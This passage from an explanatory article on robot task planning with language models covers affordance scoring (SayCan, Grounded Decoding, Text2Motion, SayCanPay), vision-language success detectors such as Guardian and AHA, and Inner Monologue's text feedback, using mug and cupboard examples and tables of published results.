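| At the counter, hand empty | Pick up the mug | 0.70 | 0.90 | **0.630** |
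| | Go to the cupboard | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.190 |
| | Open the cupboard | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| At the cupboard, holding the mug | Put the mug in the cupboard | 0.80 | 0.05 | **0.040** |
| | Put down the mug | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 |
| | Open the cupboard | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

At the counter, "pick up the mug" ranks well above the other steps. The mug is in view and within reach, so the step correctly gets a high affordance score. The robot then takes the mug to the cupboard, where it can't open the door because its only gripper is full. It gets stuck even though every affordance score in the table is accurate.

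All three products at the cupboard are tiny, but SayCan still runs the skill with the largest one, so the robot pushes the mug against the closed door. If the language score for "put down the mug" had been 0.05 instead of 0.02, that skill would have won, and the robot could have put the mug down and opened the door. Recovery depends on the language model giving a high enough probability to putting down the mug, which is an odd step given a prompt that doesn't mention the shut door.

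The outcome would be worse with the settings from the drawer tests, because every cupboard skill would count as possible once the robot stood next to the cupboard, including putting the mug inside while the door is closed.

Scoring each step against the current scene works better for the wide mug than for the slipping mug. If training had included objects too big for the gripper, "pick up the mug" would score near zero, and the plan could end with "done" after the alternatives were ruled out. That would be the right decision, although the person would not learn why. In the slipping-mug scene, the prompt still lists the pick-up as completed after the mug has fallen. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that the system cannot easily react when a skill fails despite a high score, and later work on text feedback tested SayCan under such disturbances.

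### Scoring each word as the model writes it

SayCan's method also gets expensive as the list grows, because the language model must score every skill at every step. Five verbs that apply to 50 objects and 20 locations already make 5,000 combinations. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Grounded Decoding*, apply the scores while the language model is still writing. A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Grounded Decoding chooses each token $w_n$ by

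$$w_n = \arg\max_{w} \; p_{\text{LLM}}(w \mid w_{1:n-1}, I)\;\, p_G(w_{1:n-1}, w \mid s)$$

where $p_G$ is a grounding function that scores the unfinished command against the current state. It has to make sense of fragments. After "pick up", the score should be high if the robot can pick up anything at all. Once the model adds the name of an object, it should stay high only if the robot can pick up that one.

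The formula follows from Bayes' rule under strong assumptions, including that all commands are equally likely before anyone knows the instruction or the scene. Language models favor common phrases, so a familiar command can outscore a more suitable one.

On simulated table-top tasks, Grounded Decoding took its grounding function from the controller, CLIPort, which scores every pixel where it might pick or place something. For rearranging letters in tasks that CLIPort had not seen in training, the language model alone succeeded in 19% of attempts and Grounded Decoding in 41%. For blocks and bowls, the figures were 28% and 50%. These results used beam search, which keeps several partial commands in play at once. In a box-packing task, Grounded Decoding raised the success rate from 11% to 79% using a simpler method that always takes the best next token. However, much of that improvement came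 from rules about avoiding knives and red boxes and about a user's preferences, which the ungrounded planner did not have, so the result is weak evidence for the value of looking at the scene.

Grounded Decoding took much less computation than SayCan, which used about 114 times as many tokens as the simple version and 26 times as many as the beam-search version. SayCan had a higher success rate, at 64%, compared with 50% for the simple version and 60% for the beam-search version.

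### Detectors as affordance models

Training value functions for every skill takes a lot of robot data, and an object detector is an easier substitute. If the detector finds no apple, the software lowers the score of "pick up the apple". The open-source version of SayCan, which runs on a simulated tabletop, uses the ViLD detector this way.

Huang and colleagues tried the idea on SayCan's physical robot, using OWL-ViT, a detector that can look for any object a user names. Before planning, the language model wrote a short explanation of the request. When it was about to name something that should be in the scene, it wrote a left bracket, which switched on the detector's scores, and then a right bracket to switch them off. So when asked for "the fruit", the model would name a fruit that was on the counter. SayCan then chose the steps with its usual scoring.

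When the instruction named the object, Grounded Decoding and SayCan each planned 85% of the tasks correctly and completed 57%. When it did not, Grounded Decoding planned 58% correctly and completed 44%, while SayCan planned 33% and completed 25%. The experimenters assumed all necessary objects were in the camera's view, so the systems had to pick the right object but not search for a hidden one.

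A detector reports what is present, which only partly determines what a robot can do. Its score for the wide mug would be as high as for a narrow one. Huang and colleagues note the same problem with blocks that have others stacked on top and objects that are visible but out of reach. They limited the detector to the bracketed words because it had no information about the robot's body. In the shut-cupboard scene, a detector given the word "cupboard" would find one, and the score for putting the mug in it would be high.

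### Looking ahead before the robot moves

To solve the shut-cupboard problem, a system has to estimate what a step does to the steps after it. Lin, Agia and colleagues (2023), in *Text2Motion*, do this with learned models that predict the state after each skill. The value function for the next skill then scores that predicted state, and so on to the end of the plan. The estimated probability that a plan of $H$ skills works is the product

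$$p(\text{all skills succeed}) \approx \prod_{t=1}^{H} Q_t(s_t, a_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the predicted state before step $t$, $a_t$ is a set of details such as where to grasp, and $Q_t$ is the estimated chance that the skill succeeds.

With the invented scores above, the obvious plan from the counter has an estimated chance of success of $0.90 \times 0.95 \times 0.05 \approx 0.04$. Another plan is to go to the cupboard, open it, return for the mug, pick it up, go back and put it away. If opening the door with an empty hand and placing the mug on an open shelf each work 90% of the time, the estimate for this plan is $0.95^3 \times 0.90^3 \approx 0.63$. Looking ahead therefore favors the second plan, even though its first step had the lower score at the counter.

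Text2Motion also adjusts the details of early steps to suit later ones. In one task, the robot needs a hook to pull a distant box closer. Any firm grasp on the hook would satisfy the pick-up step, but only some grasps let the robot reach the box with it, so the software takes the pull into account when choosing the grasp.

Lin and colleagues tested six table-top tasks, with ten random arrangements of each. Text2Motion succeeded 82% of the time and the earlier methods 13%. The earlier methods were a variant of SayCan that needs less computation and a variant of Inner Monologue, a system that also gives the language model text descriptions of each new state. On two tasks that needed long sequences, they completed between 50% and 80% of the subgoals but succeeded in no more than 20% of attempts, because steps that worked at the time made later ones impossible. They had the advantage that they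 could choose a new skill after a failure, while Text2Motion kept to its sequence. However, the researchers designed the tasks so that early steps would constrain later ones, and they gave every method the positions of all the relevant objects. In an ordinary kitchen, early steps would constrain later ones less often, and information about the objects would be much less reliable.

Look-ahead introduces its own errors because a value function can give a high score to a step unlike any in its training data, such as putting down a dish the robot is not holding. Lin and colleagues trained several copies of each value function and rejected any step on which the copies disagreed too much.

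The software can choose the right plan only if the language model proposes it. In the three tasks where the text description did not show what was within reach, a version of the system that scored only complete plans from the language model failed to find an acceptable plan 80% of the time. A version that built the plan skill by skill, checking whether each candidate was feasible in the predicted state, succeeded more than 90% of the time. Text2Motion combines the two methods by asking for complete plans and adding a single checked step when none of them works.

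*SayCanPay* (Hazra, Zuidberg Dos Martires and De Raedt, 2024) replaced the physical prediction with a third score, used alongside the language and feasibility scores. A "pay" model estimates how much closer an action brings the plan to its end. In an example much like the shut cupboard, a robot must fetch a box from behind a locked door, but a ball is blocking the door and the key is on the floor. Picking up the key and picking up the ball are equally feasible, and SayCan's scoring chooses the key. The robot then has to drop the key, move the ball and pick up the key again, so the plan takes nine steps. The pay score favors moving the ball first, which shortens the plan to seven steps.

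Both additional models learned from several hundred expert plans for each simulated environment. They read text descriptions and received no images. The plans were complete before execution began, so this was open-loop planning from a written description of the starting scene. The table shows how many plans out of 100 reached the goal in four of the tests. Vicuna and Flan-T5 are the language models that proposed the actions.

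| Test | Language score only | With feasibility | With feasibility and payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching objects in a grid of rooms (Vicuna) | 62 | 81 | 88 |
| Household tasks (Vicuna) | 32 | 49 | 52 |
| Blocks in bowls, familiar scenes (Flan-T5) | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| Blocks in bowls, unfamiliar scenes (Flan-T5) | 94 | 26 | 18 |

The unfamiliar scenes had new colours or more blocks. The language model alone handled them almost as well as the familiar ones, but the learned scores outweighed its correct choices and most plans failed. A bad affordance model can therefore be much worse than none. The same could happen with SayCan, because it won't choose a skill with a score near zero, however strongly the language model favors it.

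Hazra and colleagues also replaced the language model with an oracle that always included the correct action among its suggestions. On a version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, plans that used the feasibility score then succeeded 88% of the time, up from 48%. For the weaker models of that period, proposing good steps was at least as large a problem as weighing them.

### Affordances in 2025 and 2026

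A few recent systems still multiply a language score by an affordance score almost exactly as SayCan does. *ConceptBot* (Leanza, Moroncelli and colleagues, 2025) takes its affordance scores from an object detector and adds facts about the objects from ConceptNet, a public database of common-sense relations. It might add, for example, that a ceramic bowl is fragile or that a particular mushroom is poisonous. On requests that did not spell out the task, ConceptBot succeeded 87% of the time and SayCan 31%. On tasks that involved a risk, ConceptBot succeeded 76% of the time and SayCan 15%. Both systems weigh steps by affordance, so the difference probably comes from the added facts and from ConceptBot's separate step for interpreting the request. The results suggest that a score for whether the robot can do a step now contributes little to deciding whether it should.

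*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) also uses *Text2Motion*'s method of multiplying usefulness by feasibility in a predicted state. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) instead use affordances to filter a search. Predicting the results of actions with a language model is slow and often inaccurate, so they have it make predictions only for actions that are likely to have their intended effect. In simulated table-top tasks, this left fewer branches to search and earned higher rewards than predicting the results of every action. In a task of stacking three blocks with a limited search budget, however, wrong affordances caused what they call "catastrophic failures", even with the simulator itself as a perfect predictor. This agrees with the result for unfamiliar blocks in SayCanPay two years earlier.

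Other researchers use affordances in the controller or its training instead of in the planner. *LLM-Guided Task- and Affordance-Level Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a language model list different ways of doing a step, such as picking up a box from the top or from the side. A controller then learns by trial which of them works, because a plan that makes sense in words can be physically impossible. *PALM* (2026) presents a vision-language-action model that predicts upcoming affordances and its own progress through a task as part of choosing its movements. The model succeeded in 91.8% of attempts on LIBERO-Long, a benchmark of long simulated manipulation tasks.

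*Dream What I Can* (2026) replaces written steps with images of the subgoals. For example, "pick up the charger" becomes an image of how the gripper should hold it. Using a small controller with no pretraining, this approach beat π0, a large pretrained VLA, but not its successor, π0.5.

Hu, Lin and colleagues tried a more direct replacement for the scores, a planner that takes camera images as input, and compared it with SayCan. Such a planner might detect the shut door before the robot picks up the mug. Affordance prediction inside a controller does not make this possible if a separate planner chooses the order of the steps.

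## Success detectors: classifying whether a step worked

After the robot acts, a success detector uses a new observation of the scene to classify whether the step achieved its subgoal. An affordance score can't detect a failure during the step, such as the mug slipping, because it is computed beforehand.

### What the detector has to decide

Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, define the task as a function with a yes-or-no output. In the notation used above, it is

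$$D_{\text{step}}(o_{\text{before}},\, o_{\text{after}},\, I,\, l) \in \{0, 1\}$$

where $I$ is the instruction, $l$ is the step in words, and the two observations are camera images from before and after the robot carried it out. An output of 1 means that the subgoal holds.

A success detector differs from an affordance score because it uses the second image, which shows the result of the step. An accurate affordance score for "pick up the mug" is the same whether the grasp then works or fails.

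Pacaud and colleagues define a second check, which takes a whole proposed plan $x$ and only the first image:

$$D_{\text{plan}}(o_{\text{before}},\, I,\, x) \in \{0, 1\}$$

This check runs before the robot moves, so it could reject the obvious plan in the shut-cupboard scene but would miss the slip. The step check could catch the slip, but it would reveal the shut door only after the robot had tried to put the mug in the cupboard.

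The wording of the step matters too. A detector given only the step "go to the cupboard" would report success even if the mug had slipped on the way. Guardian, Pacaud and colleagues' detector, also receives the full instruction, so the missing mug is at least relevant. In *TrySee* (Hofele, Trapp and colleagues, 2026), the planner writes down the goal of each short batch of actions, and the check compares the new images with that goal. If the planner writes "the robot is at the cupboard and holding the mug", an empty gripper counts as a failure.

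A success detector can miss a failure, so the robot continues as if the step had worked, or raise a false alarm, so the robot repeats a step that had worked. Overall accuracy can mislead because it combines both errors. If 95% of steps succeed, a detector that always answers yes is 95% accurate but catches no failures. For this reason, *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) uses false-success recall as its main measure, which is the share of real failures that a detector finds among runs the robot's software has already marked as successes.

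### Classifiers for a single task

The simplest detectors are small classifiers for one task. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* compares two of them on simulated runs. One uses 39 numbers that summarise how fast the arm's twelve joints moved. The other finds the object by its colour in the final camera image and uses its horizontal position, vertical position and apparent size. Both need little compute, but neither takes words as input, so someone has to collect labelled successes and failures for every new task. That would be a lot of work for a robot with SayCan's 551 skills.

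In *Grounding Language Plans in Demonstrations Through Counterfactual Perturbations* (2024), Yanwei Wang and colleagues reduced the labelling needed to train classifiers for the phases of a plan, such as reaching for an object, carrying it and releasing it. They replayed a few human demonstrations with artificial disturbances, so that some replays still completed the task and others failed. A language model supplied the phases of the task and their order. The researchers then trained a network to predict only whether each whole replay succeeded, which avoided labelling every moment of every recording by phase.

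To predict this correctly, the network has to assign each moment to a phase in a way that explains the outcomes. In the mug example, if the mug drops halfway through a replay, the network could account for the failure by learning that the robot left the carrying phase too early. This training produces the phase classifiers as a by-product, and a controller can use them to send the robot back to reaching when it has fallen out of the carrying phase. But the classifiers cover only the demonstrated task, and someone still has to produce the replays and record how each one ended.

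### Asking a vision-language model

A VLM does not need separate training for each task, because the question can be put in words. Du, Konyushkova and colleagues took this approach in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (March 2023), training a VLM further on human judgements of success. Many later systems just send the images to a general model and ask whether the step worked. Google's developer guide *Video understanding* includes a sample prompt for finding the moment in a video when the robot completed a given task.

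The general models of 2024 were not good at judging whether a step had worked. *AHA* (Duan, Pumacay and colleagues, 2024) tested them on simulated and real failures. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, gave the right yes-or-no answer 50% of the time on RLBench, a standard set of simulated robot tasks. It scored 69% on failures from a second simulator and 55% on RoboFail, a set of recordings from a real arm. Five worked examples in the prompt raised these scores to 61%, 97% and 57%.

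AHA is their alternative, an open VLM with further training on failures. They first listed seven ways a manipulation step goes wrong:

- the gripper never closes
- the object slips out
- the hand moves to the wrong position
- it turns to the wrong angle
- it does not turn at all
- the robot acts in the wrong order
- the robot acts on the wrong object

In their example of the wrong order, which is much like the shut cupboard, the robot carries a cube towards a drawer before opening it. They then altered successful demonstrations in the simulator to produce each kind of failure, which gave about 49,000 pairs of images and questions from 79 tasks. AHA answers yes or no and, if the answer is no, explains why in a sentence.

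AHA scored 70% on new RLBench tasks, 100% on the second simulator and 64% on RoboFail's real recordings. The RoboFail result is the better guide, because the perfect score came from only 130 examples, which Duan and colleagues had made with the same failure generator as the training data. On RoboFail, AHA was about seven points ahead of GPT-4o prompted with worked examples.

The AHA paper also reports an average gain of 21.4 points over GPT-4 models when AHA was added to three existing robot systems. Only one system used AHA purely to check whether a step had worked, and it gained 5 points. The larger gains came from using AHA's explanations to rewrite a controller's training rewards (22 points) and to correct plans in a simulator (37 points).

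### How Guardian learned from manufactured failures

Pacaud and colleagues thought that simulated failures alone would not prepare a detector for real cameras. Real failures are scarce because most robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations, and letting a robot fail thousands of times is slow and can be unsafe. So they generated failure examples from successful demonstrations, both in simulation and on real robots.

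For the plan check, a language model replaced one object, destination or object state in a correct plan with a wrong one. Simple rules reordered steps, deleted a step or inserted a contradictory one. The obvious plan for the shut cupboard would count as missing a step.

To create failures for the step check, the researchers altered the robot's movements in the simulator so that the gripper stayed open, narrowly missed, handled the wrong object or left the right one in the wrong place. They could not change what had happened in real recordings, so they either changed the instruction so that it no longer matched a successful action or replaced the "after" image with the "before" image, as if nothing had moved. They also played some recordings in reverse to get more successes, so "open drawer" became "close drawer".

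The full dataset has over 36,000 examples. Given the reason for any failure, a large VLM wrote a short chain of reasoning for each example. Pacaud and colleagues then trained InternVL3-8B, an open VLM with 8 billion parameters, to write out its reasoning before answering. The table gives the share of correct answers on three sets of real recordings that Guardian had not trained on. Cosmos-Reason2 is Nvidia's open model for reasoning about physical scenes.

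| Model | RoboFail, steps | RoboFail, plans | UR5-Fail, steps | UR5-Fail, plans | RoboVQA, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% | 67% | 77% | 85% | 79% |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 78% | 53% | 59% | 67% | 76% |
| Cosmos-Reason2, trained on Guardian's data | 82% | 70% | 65% | 83% | 77% |
| Guardian | 86% | 70% | 77% | 89% | 85% |

Guardian matches or beats every other model in every column, but some of its leads are small. RoboFail has only 30 plans, so Guardian's three-point lead over GPT-4o there comes from one plan. The two models tie on the steps in UR5-Fail. That column is probably the closest to ordinary use, because its failures occurred naturally while an arm was running its own controller, and people labelled the results.

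InternVL3-8B scored 75% on RoboVQA before any further training, 66% after training on simulated failures alone, and 85% after training on both kinds. The step check was 83% accurate when the model received each camera view as a separate image and 74% accurate when the views were tiled into one, as in AHA.

On the test sets that label the kind of failure, Guardian accepted 91% of successful steps and caught 76% of failed ones. It caught 96% of failures where nothing had changed and 86% of those where the gripper had not closed, but only 61% of those where the right object ended up in the wrong place or state. A mug lying on its side at the edge of the shelf would be in that last group.

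Pacaud and colleagues also had a person read the reasoning behind 300 of its answers. In 68% to 93% of the wrong answers, depending on the test set, the first mistake was in the description of the images rather than in the logic that followed. They kept the model's image encoder fixed during training, which may be one reason these mistakes remained.

### What a retry is worth

Detection pays off when the robot can do something about a failure, and the simplest response is to try again. Suppose each skill succeeds with probability $p$. The detector catches a fraction $d$ of failures and rejects a fraction $f$ of successes. The robot gets one retry per step and then moves on. If a false alarm makes it repeat a step that had already worked, the subgoal still holds afterwards with probability $r$. The chance that a step ends well is

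$$q = p(1-f) + p f r + (1-p)\,d\,p$$

The first term covers steps that work and pass the check. The second covers steps that work, fail the check and still succeed after being repeated. The third covers failures that the detector catches and the retry fixes. The results below use $p = 0.8$ and ten steps.

| Detector | Each step | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 11% |
| Perfect | 96% | 66% |
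| Misses a tenth of failures | 94.4% | 56% |
| Also rejects a tenth of successes, and repeats work 80% of the time | 92.8% | 47% |
| The same, but a repeat always spoils a finished step | 86.4% | 23% |
| Guardian's error rates, and repeats work 80% of the time | 90.7% | 38% |

Missing a tenth of failures means a loss of ten points here. The harm from false alarms depends almost entirely on what happens when the robot needlessly repeats a step. If the repeat leaves the subgoal intact, as it probably does for "open the cupboard", the robot loses only time. Repeating "put the mug in the cupboard" is riskier, because the robot would reach in with an empty gripper and might knock the mug off the shelf.

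Subtracting $p$ from the formula shows when the detector is worth having at all:

$$q > p \quad \text{exactly when} \quad (1-p)\,d > f\,(1-r)$$

The left side shrinks as skills improve. At $p = 0.8$, Guardian's error rates pass this test even if every needless repeat ruins the step. At $p = 0.95$ they fail it under the same assumption, because $0.05 \times 0.76 = 0.038$, which is less than $f = 0.09$. About 69% of the alarms would then be false, compared with 32% at $p = 0.8$. A detector that helps a less skilled robot can therefore make a skilled one fail more often, unless repeating a step is safe.

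More retries help, but failures the detector misses limit the gain. With Guardian's error rates and retries that work 80% of the time, a ten-step task would succeed in about 53% of runs even if retries were unlimited. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) includes a similar calculation based on a detector tested on 90 moments from three kinds of robot. The detector, a general VLM called Qwen3.7-Plus, labelled 93.3% of them correctly as success, failure or still in progress. For skills that succeed 80% of the time, the paper calculates that allowing up to five retries raises the success rate of a five-step task from 33% to 91%.

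All of these figures depend on a second attempt being as likely to work as the first. In the wide-mug scene every attempt fails, so a detector that correctly reports each failed grasp would only keep the robot trying. The shut cupboard is similar if the robot is already holding the mug, because retrying the last step cannot open the door. The planner needs to receive the failure report and choose different steps.

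### Guardian on a robot

Pacaud and colleagues tested Guardian in practice by adding it to 3D-LOTUS++, a system in which a language model plans and a separate controller moves the arm. Guardian checked the plan and then each step. After a failure, the system tried again up to three times, using Guardian's reasoning as a hint. Over ten simulated tasks with 100 attempts each, average success rose from 45% to 54%. Success at opening a drawer rose from 54% to 75%, while success at lifting a black block rose only from 85% to 89%.

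The tasks on a real arm were putting food in a box, arranging fruit on plates and stacking cups. In half of the attempts, a person interfered by moving an object or swapping it for a wrong one. Each cell of this table covers 60 attempts across the three tasks.

| Detector added to the robot | Undisturbed | With interference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 15% |
| InternVL3-8B without failure training | 47% | 42% |
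| InternVL3-8B trained on failures, answering directly | 68% | 55% |
| Guardian, which reasons first | 73% | 63% |

In the second row, the untrained model helped a lot when someone was interfering and most attempts would otherwise have failed. When nobody interfered, the robot did worse with it than with no detector. Pacaud and colleagues attribute this to the model's poor ability to tell success from failure. With 60 attempts, the ten-point drop could be partly chance, but it fits the formula, in which false alarms matter more when the skills are working.

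The experiment does not measure the effects of the plan check, the step check and the hints separately, so the gains can be credited only to the combination. A yes-or-no detector alone might achieve less.

### Results on unfamiliar robots

Most published scores come from a benchmark that the detector's own makers built. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, September 2026) tested 13 detectors on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources, twelve of which used real robots. Three quarters of the failures happened naturally. The paper reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes accepted and the share of failures caught, so guessing scores 50%.

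| Detector | Type | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 77% |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | General | 75% |
| GPT-4o | General | 69% |
| Guardian | Failure detector | 63% |
| RoboReward | Failure detector | 62% |
| ViFailback | Failure detector | 59% |
| RoboFAC | Failure detector | 51% |

Guardian ranks quite differently here than in its own paper. It was the best of the 13 on recordings altered in the same way as its training data, scoring 85% against 79% for Gemini 3 Flash. On the naturally occurring failures in UR5-Fail, it scored 74%, behind GPT-4o at 76% and Gemini 3 Flash at 84%. On several sources from other laboratories, it scored between 50% and 60%. Navasardyan and colleagues point out that an artificial failure can carry traces of how it was made, and that a detector can learn to spot those traces. They could compare five specialist models with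 the models those were trained from, and all five did worse. Further training on failures can evidently make a general model worse at judging failures it was not trained on.

A detector's performance depends more on what it has to detect than on which robot is doing the task. Detectors did well when an object visibly moved or failed to move, but performed close to chance when success depended on contact. On a set of precise assembly tasks, no model scored above 60%. Detecting whether a mug has been put in a cupboard should be fairly easy, but checking that a plug is fully in its socket is hard.

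The models also tended to answer "success" when the images were unclear, which leads to missed failures, and longer reasoning did not correct this. A majority vote of the best three models scored 78%, compared with 76% for the best model alone, but took about three times the computation. Cropping the video to the part that determines the outcome raised Gemini 3 Flash's average by 2.3 points, correcting 223 wrong answers but making 160 correct ones wrong.

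Google has newer models than the one in that test. In April, Graesser and Xu (2026), in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, described success detection as how a robot decides whether to retry a step or move on. They stressed that a model must combine several camera views, since an object can be hidden from one of them. The July successor, Gemini Robotics ER 2, judges video as well as still images, to catch spills and slips that happen partway through a step. According to its official description, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), it builds on a general model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. This fits the pattern in FailBench, where strong general models made the best detectors.

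Google published its success-detection scores as a chart, and Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, a software company's blog post, copied out the numbers.

| Model | Success detection, images | Success detection, video |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 87.7% | 82.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.6% | 81.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83.3% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.1% | 74.7% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 82.9% | 76.0% |

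These are Google's own tests, so they are not comparable with FailBench's scores, and they do not separate missed failures from false alarms. The best model was still wrong on about one video in six, and it beat a general model on video by 1.4 points. Estimating progress through a task proved harder. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 put a video frame in the right one of five progress brackets 57.4% of the time. It did better at finding when a key event happened, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds, though a robot that moves on a second too early may let go of the mug before it is over the shelf.

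Giving a VLM better images may help more than using a better VLM to judge success. Hofele and colleagues tested an open general VLM on five specialised jobs, including assembling a computer and taking apart heat meters. With plain before and after images, it classified steps correctly 50.2% of the time, no better than guessing. Adding written descriptions of the unusual parts raised accuracy to 54.4%. When separate vision software named the parts and coloured them in the images, accuracy was 81.1%. It reached 91.2% when the model also had the descriptions and could request only the parts it needed to check.

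In four of the five jobs, people drew the coloured masks by hand, so those results don't include the errors real vision software would make. The fifth job, the heat meters, used a real arm and a detector trained on 181 labelled examples. Its accuracy rose from 48.7% to 97.3%, although the test covered only 11 sequences.

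## Text feedback: telling the planner what happened

A success detector can change the plan only if its result reaches the planner. A language model takes text, so the simplest way to pass the result on is to add a sentence to the prompt. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022) tried this at Google in *Inner Monologue*, three months after SayCan. SayCan's prompt recorded which skills the robot had run but not their outcomes.

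### Reports in the prompt

Inner Monologue uses an existing language model without further training. After each step, software writes a short report into the prompt, and the model continues the text with the next step. If $l_i$ is the $i$-th step and $f_i$ is the report on it, the model gives the next step the probability

$$p(l_t \mid I,\ l_1, f_1,\ \ldots,\ l_{t-1}, f_{t-1})$$

SayCan's language score had the same form without the $f$ terms. The reports depend on the kitchen, so the same instruction can now lead to different steps in different kitchens, although the language model still receives no images.

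A success report gives the outcome of the last step, and an object list names the objects in view. A progress description covers the whole task. To produce it, the language model first writes the goal as statements, such as "the yellow block is on the top left corner", and after every step a script lists the statements that are now true. The planner can also ask a person a question and receive the answer as text.

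The prompt includes worked examples. In one, the robot twice fails to pick up a bottle of water and tries again. In another, a person asks for a drink and the robot plans to fetch water, but the object list contains only tea, grapefruit soda and chips, so the robot picks up the soda instead. In a third, the robot goes to the counter and asks which drink the person would like. The model can therefore retry, replan or ask by imitating the examples. It also handled some cases that the examples did not cover, such as when a person typed that a purple block was too heavy and the model proposed finding a lighter one.

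### The slipping mug as a transcript

If the planner receives success reports and object lists, the slipping-mug scene might go as follows. This invented transcript assumes the mug lands unbroken beside the counter, where the robot can still pick it up.

| Planner's step | What happens | Report added to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the counter | The robot arrives | Success: yes. Visible: mug, kettle |
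| Pick up the mug | The gripper closes on the mug | Success: yes. Visible: mug, kettle |
| Go to the cupboard | The mug falls and the robot arrives without it | Success: yes. Visible: plates, bowls |
| Go to the counter | The robot returns | Success: yes. Visible: mug, kettle |
| Pick up the mug | The gripper closes on the mug | Success: yes. Visible: mug, kettle |
| Go to the cupboard | The robot arrives with the mug | Success: yes. Visible: mug, plates, bowls |
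| Put the mug in the cupboard | The mug is on the shelf | Success: yes. Visible: mug, plates, bowls |
| Done | | |

Recovery depends on the third report, where the only sign of the fall is that the mug is missing from the object list.

With success reports alone, the planner would go on to "put the mug in the cupboard" and receive a "no". In the prompt's examples, the planner usually repeats a step after a "no", so the robot might keep reaching into the cupboard with an empty gripper. With object lists alone, the planner could miss the failed grasp, because the list doesn't change if the gripper closes on nothing and the mug stays on the counter.

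Neither report would help much with the shut cupboard, since an object list includes "cupboard" whether the door is open or not.

### Three experiments

Huang and colleagues' first test on a real robot used an arm with a camera on its wrist. In one task, the arm had to finish a three-block tower. Two blocks were already stacked, and the upper one hid the lower one from the camera. In the other, it sorted fruit and bottles from a cluttered plate onto two empty plates. The researchers added random errors to the picking positions so that grasps would often fail. They ran each version ten times per task.

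| Feedback | Finish the tower | Sort fruit and bottles | Both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object list at the start | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Object list after every step | 40% | 50% | 45% |
| Success reports | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Object lists and success reports | 100% | 80% | 90% |

Each kind of report addressed a different cause of failure. New object lists revealed hidden objects, and success reports led to a second try after a bad grasp. If the two causes are independent, the arm needed no retries in about 45% of runs (the success rate with only object lists), and the first object list was good enough in about 40% (the success rate with only success reports). Both would then be true in about 18% of runs, which is close to the 20% success rate with neither report. Either report alone looks weak because the other cause still makes more than half of the runs fail. With only 20 runs per version,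 however, the match could be partly luck.

The second test used SayCan's robot, skills and affordance scores in an office kitchen, with PaLM as the language model. It had eight instructions, such as "I spilled my coke, can you bring me something to clean it up", and 120 runs in total. In some runs, people deliberately made skills fail.

| Task | SayCan | With success reports | With object lists as well |
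|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up objects | 50% | 63% | 75% |
| Fetching and carrying | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Drawers | 83% | 83% | 100% |
| Picking up objects, with interference | 13% | 25% | 33% |
| Fetching and carrying, with interference | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| Drawers, with interference | 0% | 44% | 44% |
| All runs | 30.8% | 48.7% | 60.4% |

SayCan almost never recovered from interference. The feedback also helped when nobody interfered, though less. Most of the individual percentages probably come from fewer than ten runs, so the totals are more reliable than any single row.

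The simulated test had the most runs, with 50 attempts at each of eight block-and-bowl tasks. Every version received one object list at the start, and the researchers added noise to the camera image and to the arm's chosen positions.

| Task | Object list only | With success reports | With progress descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 80% | 90% | 94% |
| Blocks in matching bowls | 56% | 70% | 82% |
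| Blocks in mismatched bowls | 62% | 76% | 86% |
| All blocks in one bowl | 52% | 46% | 56% |
| All blocks on one side or corner | 30% | 28% | 30% |
| Blocks in different corners | 20% | 20% | 26% |
| Stack all the blocks | 4% | 10% | 26% |
| Stack them on a given side or corner | 0% | 4% | 6% |

Averaged over the eight tasks, the success rate was 38% with the object list only, 43% with success reports and 51% with progress descriptions. Progress descriptions brought the largest relative gain in stacking because the arm can knock over an unfinished tower. They show when earlier blocks have fallen, while a success report covers only the latest block. Even so, three out of four stacking attempts failed, and almost all failed when the tower had to stand in a given place. The planner was probably not the main limit there, since the arm often misplaces blocks even when correctly told to put a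 fallen one back.

A controller trained directly on the full tasks, without a language model, sometimes did better. It stacked the blocks in 32% of attempts and put them all in one bowl in 94%, though it needed a perfect signal for when to stop. It never succeeded on the four tasks outside its training.

### Where the reports came from

Some of the reports were more accurate than a robot could have produced by itself.

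| Experiment | Object lists | Success reports |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated table | Simulator | Script with the true object positions |
| Real table | Object detector | Script comparing detected and intended positions |
| Real kitchen | People | Trained image classifier |

The progress descriptions, used only in simulation, also relied on the true positions. In the kitchen, people wrote the object lists, so the rise from 48.7% to 60.4% measures the benefit of nearly perfect lists. Huang and colleagues tested two detectors in place of people on ten kitchen episodes. One missed 28% of the objects, and about 60% of the other's detections were wrong. Detection was easier on the real table, where there were only a few toy objects and the detector had a list of their possible names. Errors in the success reports also caused some of the kitchen robot's runs to fail.

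The language models sometimes ignored correct reports and proposed steps with objects that were not in the scene. In 2025, Chakraborty and colleagues found that newer models had the same fault when their object lists lacked what the task needed. A sentence in the prompt shifts the probabilities of possible next steps but doesn't rule any out.

### From "no" to a reason

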